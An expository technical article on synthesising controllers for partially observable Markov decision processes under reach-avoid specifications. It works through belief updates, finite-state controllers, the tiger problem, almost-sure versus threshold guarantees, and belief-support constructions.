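# Synthesising safe controllers under partial observability: reach-avoid specifications and the limits of their guarantees

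## Acting on incomplete information: models, beliefs and controllers

Controller synthesis automatically constructs a decision rule for a machine from a mathematical model of its environment and a precise statement of what must and must not happen there. This is harder under partial observability, when the machine has to act without a full view of its situation because its sensors are noisy or different situations produce the same reading. The basic model comes from operations research, and artificial intelligence researchers adopted it for planning. The demand for guarantees comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems.

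Suppose a robot must reach a charging station and starts in one of two corridors that its sensors cannot tell apart. A left turn leads to the charger in the east corridor but down a staircase in the west one. Both corridors open onto a lobby, which the robot can recognise. Turning left at once is a gamble, so a better plan is to drive back to the lobby, enter the east corridor from there, and then turn left. The camera image in the corridor is the same as before, but the robot now has a record of how it got there. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, started from a similar robot in an office building, whose movements also sometimes fall short or overshoot.

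If an engineer tests the plan by running it a thousand times and the robot never falls, the test shows only, at 95 per cent confidence, that it falls in fewer than about three runs in a thousand. Showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs without a fall, which becomes impractical for rare and serious failures. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. This would take existing fleets tens and sometimes hundreds of years. A formal guarantee relies on a proof about a model instead of a sample of runs. The proof covers every run that the model allows, however long, and is available before the robot first moves. It holds only for the model, so if the map omits a staircase,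 the proof does not cover that staircase.

### States, observations and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that chooses actions whose effects are random. It is a tuple ⟨S, Act, P, b₀⟩, where S is a finite set of states, Act is a finite set of actions, P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and b₀ gives the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The robot's MDP has five states (lobby, east corridor, west corridor, charger and stairs), and b₀ gives each corridor probability 0.5.

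In an MDP the agent always knows its state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops that assumption by adding a finite set Ω of observations and a function obs: S → Ω, which specifies what the agent observes in each state. For the robot, obs(east) = obs(west) = "corridor". States with the same observation must also offer the same actions. Otherwise the agent could tell them apart by their available actions, as *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) points out.

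A POMDP with a fixed observation for each state can still model a sensor that errs at random if the state includes the latest reading. For example, "east corridor, sensor reads corner" and "east corridor, sensor reads corridor" become two states. The resulting POMDP is only polynomially larger.

The agent can base its choices only on its history, the sequence h = z₀a₀z₁a₁…zᵢ of observations and actions so far. A policy σ assigns each history an action or a probability distribution over actions, and is deterministic if it always assigns a single action. Because σ takes histories as input rather than sequences of states, it must make the same choice, or use the same distribution, in any two runs with the same history.

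A memoryless policy uses only the latest observation, so it is a function from Ω to actions or distributions over actions. Such policies can maximise the probability of reaching a target in an MDP, but they can fail badly in a POMDP, as the corridor robot shows. Assume that every movement works as intended and that the robot always enters the east corridor from the lobby. Under a deterministic memoryless policy, the robot must do the same thing in both corridors. If the robot turns left, it falls down the stairs with probability 0.5. If the robot drives back, it moves back and forth between lobby and corridor for ever.

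The robot can do somewhat better by choosing at random. If it turns left with probability x whenever it is in a corridor, and drives back otherwise, it reaches the charger with probability 1 − x/2 for any x above zero, since the only danger is a left turn on the first try in the west corridor. Making x smaller brings this probability arbitrarily close to 1, but at x = 0 it drops to 0 because the robot never turns. No memoryless policy reaches the charger with certainty.

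One bit of memory does. A finite-state controller is a policy with a finite set N of memory states, a starting memory state n₀, and two functions. In memory state n, on observation z, the controller takes action γ(n, z) and moves to memory state δ(n, z). The robot needs two memory states, "lost" and "came from the lobby":

- In "lost", on observing a corridor, it drives back and stays in "lost".
- In "lost", on observing the lobby, it enters the east corridor and switches to "came from the lobby".
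- In "came from the lobby", on observing a corridor, it turns left.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a robot on a grid of six cells, two of which look the same. A policy that always makes the same move in both has no chance of reaching the goal while avoiding the hazard. Their finite-memory policy moves the robot east twice, which makes it more likely to be in the second of the two cells, and then south. This policy can still fail because the robot's movements are unreliable.

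### From controller to Markov chain

Once a controller is in place, no choices remain. The POMDP and the controller together form a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state by chance alone. Its states are pairs (s, n) of an environment state and a memory state, and its transition probabilities are

P((s, n), (s′, n′)) = P(s, γ(n, obs(s)), s′) if n′ = δ(n, obs(s)), and 0 otherwise.

The chain has at most |S| × |N| states, whereas a policy with unlimited memory would give an infinite Markov chain, with a separate state for every history. This difference is the main practical reason for interest in finite-state controllers.

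In a finite Markov chain, the probability x(s) of ever reaching a target set T from state s comes from a system of linear equations. x(s) is 1 if s is in T and 0 if no path leads from s to T, which a search of the graph establishes. For every other state, x(s) is the average of x over the successor states, weighted by their probabilities. These equations have exactly one solution, by a textbook theorem restated in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, 2025). Uniqueness depends on finding the zero states first, because a state that only loops back to itself would otherwise contribute the equation x = x, which every number satisfies. To count only the runs that avoid forbidden states on the way to T, one turns those states into dead ends before setting up the equations.

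Solving linear equations takes polynomial time, so the whole check is polynomial in the sizes of the POMDP and the controller. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this kind of chain with a robot on a four-by-three grid that registers only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. A controller with four memory states moves the robot right three times, then up and down within a safe stretch for ever. The robot reaches that stretch as planned with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. The chain has only 12 × 4 = 48 pairs of cell and memory state.

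The equations have an exact solution, but a model checker, the program that sets them up and solves them, can still get it wrong. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) lists ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, floating-point rounding and faults in third-party libraries as possible causes. It proposes that the model checker supply, with each result, separately checkable evidence for an upper and a lower bound.

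### Beliefs and the two-door problem

A controller's memory states are a designer's shorthand for the past. The full summary is the belief, a probability distribution b over S in which b(s) is the probability of being in state s given the history. The starting belief is b₀. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, z) · Σₛ b(s) · P(s, a, s′) / Pr(z | b, a)

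The sum is the probability of reaching s′ after the action, given the old belief. The factor O(s′, a, z) is the probability of observing z on arrival in s′. In a POMDP with fixed observations, it is 1 if obs(s′) = z and 0 if not, so the update assigns probability 0 to every state that does not match the observation. The denominator is the overall probability of observing z, and dividing by it makes the new belief sum to 1.

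Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four cells in a row, of which only the third, the goal, looks different. Moves succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go the opposite way, and a robot that runs into a wall stays put. At first the robot is equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4. After it moves east and does not observe the goal, the probabilities for those cells become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such move they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Although both observations were the same, the robot is now probably in the last cell, because from most other cells it would have reached the goal by now or be about to.

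The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that an agent that knows its belief can learn nothing more about its present state from the history. A policy can therefore take the belief as its input instead of the history, and the POMDP can be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs. The agent always knows its current belief, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

The standard small example is the "tiger" problem, which appears in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman and in their 1998 paper. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward, and can open a door or listen first. In the original version, listening carries a small penalty, opening the tiger's door carries a large one, and the problem restarts after a door is opened. Without rewards, the problem has a hazard behind one door and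 a goal behind the other, and each placement has probability 0.5. Opening a door ends the run. Listening doesn't move the hazard, and it correctly indicates the hazard's side with probability 0.85.

Suppose the first signal is "left". The probability that the hazard is on the left and the signal is correct is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, and the probability that the hazard is on the right and the signal is wrong is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. These sum to 0.5, so the belief that the hazard is on the left becomes 0.425 / 0.5 = 0.85. After a second "left", the corresponding probabilities are 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the belief rises to 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97. If the second signal had been "right", it would have cancelled the first and returned the belief to 0.5.

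Each signal multiplies or divides the odds by the same factor, 0.85/0.15, so the belief depends only on how many more signals point to one side than to the other. With a lead of three, the belief is about 0.995. However long the agent listens, the belief never reaches 1, so both placements of the hazard stay in the belief support, the set of states with positive probability.

Since only the lead counts, a controller can do without the arithmetic. For their version with rewards, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy is to listen until one side leads by two, and then open the other door. With the latest signal as the observation, three memory states are enough to carry it out:

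| Lead before the latest signal | No signal yet | Signal "left" | Signal "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Listen, stay at even | Listen, go to "left by one" | Listen, go to "right by one" |
| Left by one | Cannot occur | Open the right door | Listen, go to even |
| Right by one | Cannot occur | Listen, go to even | Open the left door |

How often does this controller open the safe door? Let x₀, x₊ and x₋ be the probabilities of eventually doing so when the signals are even, when the correct side leads by one and when the wrong side does. The equations of the Markov chain are

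x₊ = 0.85 + 0.15·x₀

x₋ = 0.85·x₀

x₀ = 0.85·x₊ + 0.15·x₋

and their solution is x₀ = 0.7225 / 0.745, again about 0.97. The agreement with the belief is no accident, because the controller opens a door only when the belief stands at that value. Waiting for a lead of three would raise the figure to about 0.995 at the cost of two more memory states. Poorer hearing also calls for more memory. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the reliability of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the best policy had to wait for a lead of five, and they note that no known bound ties the size of the best controller to the size of the problem.

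### Verification and synthesis

The calculation for the two doors is an example of verification, because the controller was given and the equations determined how well it performs. In synthesis, the task is to find a policy that meets a given specification on a given POMDP, together with a proof that it does. Engineers call such a controller correct by construction. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe a clear shift in their field from checking fixed systems towards synthesis, especially in robotics. One of their examples is a planner for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors. In a real-world trial, its policies did better than existing hand-designed ones.

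Synthesising a controller is much harder than checking one. Checking a given finite-state controller takes polynomial time, whereas no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy keeps the agent safe with more than a given probability. Fixing the number of memory states in advance makes the search more manageable. As *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) explains, a controller with k memory states exists for a POMDP exactly when a memoryless policy exists for a larger POMDP with the k memory states built in. The task is then to choose the probability of each action for each observation. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) showed that this is equivalent to finding values for the variables in a Markov chain's transition probabilities. The corridor robot that turns left with probability x is such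 a chain with one variable, and a solver has to work with its formula, 1 − x/2, and the sudden drop at x = 0. Even with the memory fixed, the problem is NP-hard, so no one expects an algorithm that is fast on every instance.

Checking a controller takes much less computation than finding one, so the controller can come from an untrusted source. Chakraborty and colleagues take suggested actions from a planner that samples possible futures and offers no guarantee. They generalise the suggestions into a finite-state controller and pass it to a model checker. If the check fails, the runs that violate the specification go back to the learning step, which corrects the controller where it disagrees with the planner. If the check succeeds, the guarantee is as good as for a controller derived by pure proof, because it depends on the final check and not on the planner.

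## What a reach-avoid specification requires and why it is used

A reach-avoid specification defines a task by two disjoint sets of states, REACH and AVOID. A run meets the specification if it enters REACH at some step without entering AVOID first. For the corridor robot, REACH contains the charger and AVOID contains the stairs. In the two-door problem, opening the safe door leads to REACH and opening the other door leads to AVOID.

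In temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, the same requirement is written ¬AVOID U REACH, or "not AVOID until REACH". The operator U also requires that REACH eventually becomes true. A run therefore fails if it enters an AVOID state before reaching REACH, or if it never reaches REACH, as when the robot stays safe but moves back and forth between lobby and corridor for ever.

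The formula doesn't restrict what happens after arrival, so a robot that reaches the charger and later rolls down the stairs still satisfies it. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) makes every REACH and AVOID state absorbing, so a run that enters one stays there. This suits tasks that end at the goal, and it makes the probability of meeting the specification equal to the probability of reaching REACH. If the danger continues after arrival, the designer needs the stronger formula G¬AVOID ∧ F REACH, where G means "always" and F means "eventually".

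The term "reach-avoid" comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. The deterministic problem is to find every starting state from which some control steers the system to a target set without touching an obstacle. Mohajerin Esfahani, Chatterjee and Lygeros (2012), in *The Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem and Set Characterization for Diffusions*, mention air traffic management and the security of power networks as applications. When disturbances are random, the problem involves probabilities, as in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems: A stochastic reach-avoid decision problem* (2010). According to Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues, in *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, the reach-avoid problem generalised earlier work on the probability of staying safe.

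Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues ask whether some policy can, with at least a given probability, bring the system into the target set by time T without first entering the avoid set. A variant requires the system to be in the target set exactly at time T. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, still use the first definition almost unchanged, for problems that include a drifting car. Work in this tradition usually sets a deadline and lets the controller see the state. In the game that Ding and colleagues study, even the adversary measures the state at every step. The POMDP version assumes neither a deadline nor a controller that can see the state.

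### Four strengths of guarantee

A policy allows many runs, so a specification must also define how many of them have to succeed. The table lists four such requirements and applies each to the two doors, first with the usual signals and then with an extra kind of signal explained below.

| Strength | What must exist | Signals 85% reliable | Rare conclusive signals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | A policy under which every possible run succeeds | No | No |
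| Almost-sure | A policy that succeeds with probability 1 | No | Yes |
| Limit-sure | For every ε > 0, a policy that succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold λ | A policy that succeeds with probability at least λ | Yes, for every λ < 1 | Yes |

A robot can reach its goal almost surely without reaching it surely. For example, a robot next to its goal might have moves that succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise leave it in place. After n attempts it is still outside the goal with probability 0.1ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so it arrives almost surely. But it does not arrive surely, because a run in which every move fails is possible.

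Within the model, an almost-sure guarantee means that no possible run enters AVOID. A run that enters AVOID does so after finitely many steps, and every finite run that can happen has positive probability, so a single such run would make the probability of entering AVOID greater than zero. The guarantee still allows runs that never reach the goal, provided their total probability is zero.

Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, illustrate the gap between almost-sure and limit-sure with an agent that observes nothing and can either wait or commit. Each time it waits, it may move unnoticed from a first state to a second. Committing in the second state reaches the target, while committing in the first causes permanent failure. If the move has probability one half, an agent that waits n times and then commits fails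 with probability 1/2ⁿ. Waiting longer can make this probability arbitrarily small, but no finite wait makes it zero, and an agent that waits forever never reaches the target. Even a memoryless agent that commits with probability x > 0 at each step succeeds with probability (1 − x)/(1 + x), which approaches 1 as x approaches 0.

Almost-sure and limit-sure satisfaction can differ only when the specification includes a goal and the state is hidden. Asadi and colleagues note that the two coincide in a fully observable MDP. They also coincide under partial observability if the agent only has to avoid unsafe states. Over any fixed number of steps, an agent with finitely many actions and observations has only finitely many deterministic plans, so if plans can bring the probability of staying safe arbitrarily close to 1, at least one plan makes it exactly 1. Such plans for longer and longer periods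 can then be combined into a policy that stays safe for ever.

### Listening at the doors

In the two-door problem, an agent that listens until one side leads by k signals opens a door when the odds of being right are (0.85/0.15)ᵏ to 1. It opens the wrong door with probability

1 / (1 + (0.85/0.15)ᵏ)

For k = 2 this is 3.0%, for k = 3 it is 0.55%, and for k = 8 it is just under one in a million. Being more cautious takes little extra time, since the agent needs 2.7 signals on average for k = 2, 4.2 for k = 3 and 11.4 for k = 8. It stops listening with probability 1, because the lead tends to drift towards the correct side. So for any threshold below one, there is a k that meets it.

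Yet no policy wins almost surely. The agent has to open a door to reach the goal, and no finite number of signals can rule out the hazard being behind it. If the hazard is on the right, the probability of ten "left" signals in a row is still about six in a billion. The agent can be certain of avoiding the hazard only if it never opens a door, which means it never reaches the goal.

A signal that rules one side out would help, but sharper hearing would not, even if it were right 99.9999% of the time. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) adds two rare signals to the tiger problem, one that can occur only when the tiger is on the left and one that can occur only when it is on the right. If each attempt at listening produces the conclusive signal with probability 1%, an agent that waits for it needs 100 attempts on average and then opens the safe door without risk. The agent wins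 almost surely, but not surely, because the signal might never come.

A designer has to choose between almost-sure, limit-sure and threshold guarantees. Asadi and colleagues point out that the right threshold can be hard to set because every model is a simplification, whereas almost-sure and limit-sure guarantees don't require one. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues object that almost-sure requirements can be too strict when the aim is only to control the probability of undesirable events. The two-door example supports their objection, because a designer who insists on an almost-sure guarantee gets no controller, even though about eleven signals would bring the risk below one in a million. However, almost-sure guarantees have a computational advantage, since an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether an almost-sure policy exists, while the limit-sure and threshold questions are undecidable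 in general.

A probability threshold also does not distinguish between two kinds of failure. In *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2018) give the example of a robot that must have at least a 90% probability of reaching a goal area without crashing. The remaining 10% of runs could all end in crashes, or the robot could circle harmlessly for ever in all of them. *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (2018) sets separate limits on the probability of missing the goal and the probability of being in an unsafe state.

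### Why ask for both halves

Reach-avoid specifications include a goal because an agent can often satisfy avoidance alone by doing nothing. For example, a robot that stays parked in the lobby never falls down the stairs, and an agent in the tiger problem that only listens never opens the door with the tiger behind it. An agent that does move may end up in a dead end, where it is safe but can no longer reach its goal.

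Some systems, such as cooling systems, only have to stay safe and have no goal state to reach. Reach-avoid methods can handle this case too, because the probability of staying in a safe set is one minus the probability of ever reaching a state outside it, a relation that Ding and colleagues use. A designer can also express the goal through a reward instead of the specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) defines an avoid-only specification alongside the reach-avoid one, for agents that learn to collect reward while obeying the constraint. The reward can encourage the agent to reach the goal, but nothing guarantees that it will.

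A specification that only requires reaching the goal has the opposite fault, since it permits harm on the way. A delivery robot that knocks over a pedestrian and drives on still delivers the parcel. Requiring the policy to reach the goal with probability one already rules out many harms. For example, a robot that falls down the stairs will not reach its charger, so such a policy must avoid the stairs anyway. AVOID therefore matters mainly for harms that don't stop the agent from reaching its goal, which in robotics include most harms to other people.

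A harder objection is that AVOID contains only what someone thought to include. If the model has no state for "pedestrian on the floor", a policy can meet the specification and still injure people. Reward functions have the same weakness. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) includes missing attributes among eight sanity checks for rewards, because an outcome left out of the reward function does not affect the reward.

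### Harm as a penalty

Most planning and learning methods would instead give the corridor robot a positive reward for reaching the charger and a penalty for falling down the stairs. The robot then maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, for a discount factor γ below one.

Suppose γ = 0.95 and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. A safe route takes 40 steps. A shorter route takes 10 steps but has a 1% chance of ending in harm at the last step, with penalty C. The expected values are

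safe route: 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.129

short route: 0.95¹⁰ · (0.99 − 0.01·C) ≈ 0.593 − 0.006·C

The short route has the higher value until the penalty C exceeds about 77.5. If a designer sets the penalty at 50 times the value of the goal, which may look severe, the agent still takes a 1% risk of harm to save 30 steps.

A penalty of 100 would fix this case, but the agent would still take the short route if its risk were below about 0.8%. For a risk of 0.1%, the penalty must exceed about 784. Any fixed penalty leaves some risk small enough to be worth taking. The break-even penalty also depends on the discount factor, falling to about 25 at γ = 0.99. An almost-sure specification excludes the short route at any positive risk, without requiring the designer to tune a penalty.

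*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, a 2009 paper on a related control problem, offers a way to interpret the discount factor. Discounting by 0.95 has the same effect as assuming that every step has a 5% chance of ending the run. Under that assumption, the safe route reaches the goal only 12.9% of the time, so it makes sense to hurry, but the assumption is wrong for a robot that nobody is about to switch off.

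The classic tiger problem has the same trade-off. With the rewards that Kaelbling and colleagues chose, +10 for the right door, −100 for the tiger and −1 for listening, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. The agent then meets the tiger 3.0% of the time. Waiting for a lead of three would raise the average reward per door from about 4.0 to about 5.2. But the problem restarts after each door, and an agent that listens longer opens fewer doors in the same number of steps, so its average reward per step would fall from about 1.08 to about 0.98.

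Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. To assess such trades, they calculated some of the reward functions' indifference points, the levels of risk at which a function rates a gamble and a safer alternative equally. Even under the most risk-averse of these functions, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 and still count as acceptable. Thirteen of the publications also rewarded ways of driving rather than outcomes, for example by penalising lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. REACH and AVOID specify only outcomes, so the controller is free to choose how to meet them.

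These are faults of particular rewards, and dropping the discounting largely fixes them. If the agent receives 1 on first entering REACH and nothing otherwise, and AVOID is absorbing, its expected undiscounted reward equals the probability of meeting the specification. The safe route then scores 1 and the short one 0.99. *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses this reward to apply existing planners to logical specifications.

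With discounting, by contrast, no reward represents safety or reachability exactly. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a penalty of −1 for entering a bad state approximates the probability of staying safe as the discount factor approaches 1. But their planner runs at its default of 0.95, which is one more reason their method needs a model checker at the end. Junges and colleagues add that probabilities close to 0 or 1 require a discount factor close to 1, which drastically reduces the size of problem that discounted methods can handle. In *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024) therefore adapt these methods to work without discounting.

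Even with an undiscounted reward, the optimal value doesn't determine whether an almost-sure policy exists. In the two-door problem the optimal value is 1, but policies can only get arbitrarily close to it.

The other defence of rewards is that people do trade safety against speed, so a specification that ignores speed is too crude. Under a reach-avoid specification, a route of 40 steps and one of 40,000 both win. Carr and colleagues address this by adding a second kind of specification, which bounds the expected cost of reaching the goal safely, for example to ten steps on average. Another option is to maximise a reward among the winning policies only. This constraint may lower the reward the agent can collect, but it stops the agent from visiting AVOID for any reward, however large.

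### Tasks that reduce to reach-avoid

Two sets of states, REACH and AVOID, can describe a realistic task because a state can also record part of the past. If the robot has to collect a parcel in the lobby before going to the charger, the designer adds one bit to the state, which switches on when the robot picks up the parcel. REACH then contains the states in which the robot is at the charger and the bit is on. For a deadline of 20 steps, the designer adds a step counter, and AVOID contains the states in which the counter has run out.

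Bouton and colleagues describe the general construction for linear temporal logic (LTL), which combines "always", "eventually", "until" and "next" with the ordinary logical connectives. An algorithm translates the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that tracks progress using the labels that hold in each state visited. It then combines the automaton with the POMDP, so each state of the enlarged model pairs an environment state with an automaton state. The agent's belief covers both parts, so the agent need not observe its own progress. The automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the number of labels in the formula, although heuristics often keep it reasonable. A formula with a single "until", such as ¬AVOID U REACH, needs no enlargement.

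The construction is exact for tasks that a finite run can settle, such as collecting the parcel and delivering it. Tasks that go on for ever are harder. For example, no finite run can fulfil or permanently violate "keep visiting A", written GF A. With full observability, such tasks can still be reduced to reachability. *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (2018) states that the best probability of fulfilling such a task equals the best probability of reaching an accepting end component, which is a part of the enlarged model where the agent can remain for ever and fulfil the task while there.

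For tasks that never end, the validity of this step depends on what the agent can observe, although Bouton and colleagues carry it over to POMDPs and present it as independent of observability. Suppose a robot is in one of two rooms that look alike, each with a left and a right lever. In one room it must pull the left lever at every step, in the other the right one, and the wrong lever drops it through a trapdoor for good. Its task is to keep visiting a room. A robot that can see which room it is in can continue forever, so both rooms belong to accepting end components and the reduction gives a success probability of 1. But a robot that is equally likely to be in either room and cannot tell them apart has a probability of only 0.5 of surviving the first pull.

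No algorithm can translate every formula into the task of reaching a target on a finite enlarged POMDP. According to *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013), an algorithm can decide whether some policy almost surely reaches a target, but no algorithm can decide whether some policy almost surely stays out of a set A from some point on. If an algorithm could always translate the second kind of task into the first, the second would be decidable too. Belly and colleagues show that the second kind becomes decidable when every transition has some chance of producing a signal that reveals the new state, as in their version of the tiger problem.

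Other requirements do not fit a reach-avoid specification because they do not concern individual runs of states. A limit on the average number of steps applies to all the runs of a policy together, so a single long run does not violate it. "Open a door only when at least 99% sure" concerns the agent's belief. Opening the same door with the same hazard behind it may be permitted after one history and forbidden after another, so no set of environment states can express the rule. To express a rule about beliefs, the goal and safe sets have to contain beliefs instead of states, as they do in *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*.

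## Winning policies and the set of possible states

A policy is winning from a belief b if it meets the reach-avoid specification almost surely when the run starts with that belief. Junges and colleagues define this by two conditions on the policy σ:

Pr(σ enters AVOID from b) = 0

Pr(σ reaches REACH from b) = 1

A belief is winning if at least one policy wins from it. Because AVOID states are absorbing, the second condition implies the first.

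Whether a belief is winning depends only on its support, the set of states the agent may be in. There are infinitely many beliefs, but a finite POMDP has only finitely many supports, which is why an algorithm can decide the almost-sure problem.

### Why the exact probabilities drop out

Fix a policy σ, and let r(s) be the probability that σ reaches REACH if the run starts in state s. If the starting state is drawn from a belief b with support B, the overall probability of reaching REACH is the average

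Pr(σ reaches REACH from b) = Σₛ b(s) · r(s), summed over the states s in B.

The weights b(s) in this sum are all positive and add up to 1. No r(s) exceeds 1, so the sum equals 1 only if every r(s) equals 1. Therefore σ wins from b exactly when it wins from each state in B.

This condition depends on the set B but not on the probabilities b(s). So if σ wins from b, it also wins from any belief b′ with the same support, and if no policy wins from b, none wins from b′. A policy that calculates beliefs as it runs must still calculate them as if it had started from b, so that it makes the same choices after the same history.

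The argument does not hold for a threshold specification, because the probability of success is averaged over the belief and so depends on more than its support. Suppose the agent at the two doors must succeed with probability at least 0.95. If it believes the hazard is on the left with probability 0.97, it can open the right door immediately. If that probability is 0.5, it has to listen first, even though the belief has the same support.

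The transition probabilities also don't affect whether a policy wins, as long as the same transitions remain possible. A finite-state controller and the POMDP together form a Markov chain, and the controller wins exactly when the goal can be reached from every pair of environment state and memory state that the chain can reach. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, 2015) uses this fact.

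If a reachable pair has no such path, the run enters that pair with positive probability and then never arrives. If every reachable pair has one, the run arrives with probability 1. The chain has finitely many pairs, say m, so the shortest path from each takes at most m steps, and the chain follows it with at least some probability p > 0. After k rounds of m steps, the probability of not having arrived is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. The size of p affects only how long the robot is likely to take.

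Chatterjee and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the controller's random choices. The guarantee depends on which actions the controller takes with positive probability, not on how likely each one is, so a designer can make them equally likely without losing it. The search for a winning policy therefore needs only the transition graph, which a designer may know even when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

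In artificial intelligence, the same problem is also called strong cyclic planning. It differs from contingent planning, where the policy must win surely, that is, for every possible sequence of random outcomes, as if an opponent chose them.

### Updating the set of possible states

An agent can keep track of its support without calculating a belief. Let post(B, a) be the set of all states that action a can lead to from some state in B. If the agent takes action a and then observes z, its new support is

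B′ = post(B, a) ∩ {s′ : obs(s′) = z}

The agent collects every possible successor of every state it may have been in, then discards those that do not match the observation. Bayes' rule gives positive probability to exactly the remaining states. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) proves this update rule for games in which an opponent chooses the next state, and calls the set the player's knowledge.

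The corridor robot starts with the support {east, west}. Driving back gives {lobby}, entering the east corridor then gives {east}, and turning left gives {charger}. Turning left at the start could lead to {charger} or {stairs}. The robot gets the same observation at the start and after entering the east corridor, but the support is {east, west} the first time and {east} the second.

The supports can themselves serve as the states of a finite model, the belief-support MDP. Each state of this MDP is a non-empty set of POMDP states that share an observation. Taking action a in B leads, with some positive probability, to each non-empty set B′ that the update can produce. Since the agent always knows its support, nothing in this MDP is hidden. Junges and colleagues carry the specification over as follows:

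- A support is in AVOID if at least one of its members is in AVOID.
- A support is in REACH only if all of its members are in REACH.

A support is ruled out if any of its members is in AVOID, because the agent is in each member with positive probability. Having one member in REACH does not guarantee that the agent has reached its goal, because the agent may be in another member that is outside REACH.

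### When the support is not enough

The belief-support MDP is exact for the avoid half of the specification, but solving it like any other MDP can give a wrong answer for the reach half, because its states do not record where the agent really is.

A goal that is reached almost surely in the belief-support MDP may not be reached almost surely in the POMDP, as an example adapted from *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) shows. From state 0, the system moves at random to state 1 or state 2, which look the same to the agent. From state 1 it can move to state 3, which the agent can recognise, but it never leaves state 2. The paper uses the example for a safety problem in which state 3 is unsafe. If state 3 is the goal instead, the probability of success is below 1, because the system may enter state 2. In the belief-support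 MDP, however, the support {1, 2} leads either to {3} or back to {1, 2}, each with a fixed positive probability, so the MDP reaches {3} almost surely. In the POMDP, the longer the agent goes without observing state 3, the more likely it is to be in state 2, and the support doesn't reflect this shift.

The opposite error occurs when the agent cannot recognise its goal. Suppose a robot's last move sometimes fails and the goal looks the same as the cell before it. The robot reaches the goal almost surely by repeating the move. But after the first attempt its support always contains both cells, so it never lies wholly in REACH, and the robot cannot win in the belief-support MDP.

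Chatterjee and colleagues' 2007 construction for games avoids both errors by using pairs (B, s) of a support and the true state. The policy can depend only on B because s is hidden, but the analysis can follow s to the goal. Let W be a set of supports that contain no states in AVOID. An action is permitted in B only if every support it can lead to is also in W. All supports in W are winning if, from every pair (B, s) with B in W, some path of permitted actions leads the true state to REACH. A policy that chooses at random among the permitted actions then wins, by the argument about repeated rounds above.

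Conversely, the set of all winning supports meets this condition. A winning policy never takes an action that could lead to a losing support, since it would then fail with positive probability. It must also have a path to the goal from every state the agent may be in.

Junges and colleagues describe the POMDP problem and the belief-support problem as equivalent, but the two examples show that this claim is too strong. Their faster method, which uses a solver for logical formulas to search for policies, doesn't depend on this equivalence because it requires a path to the goal from each individual state.

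### Subsets, unions and the two doors

If a policy wins from a support, it also wins from every non-empty subset, because it wins from each state in the support. An agent therefore keeps its guarantee if it rules out some of those states. A program can also save storage by recording a winning support without listing its subsets.

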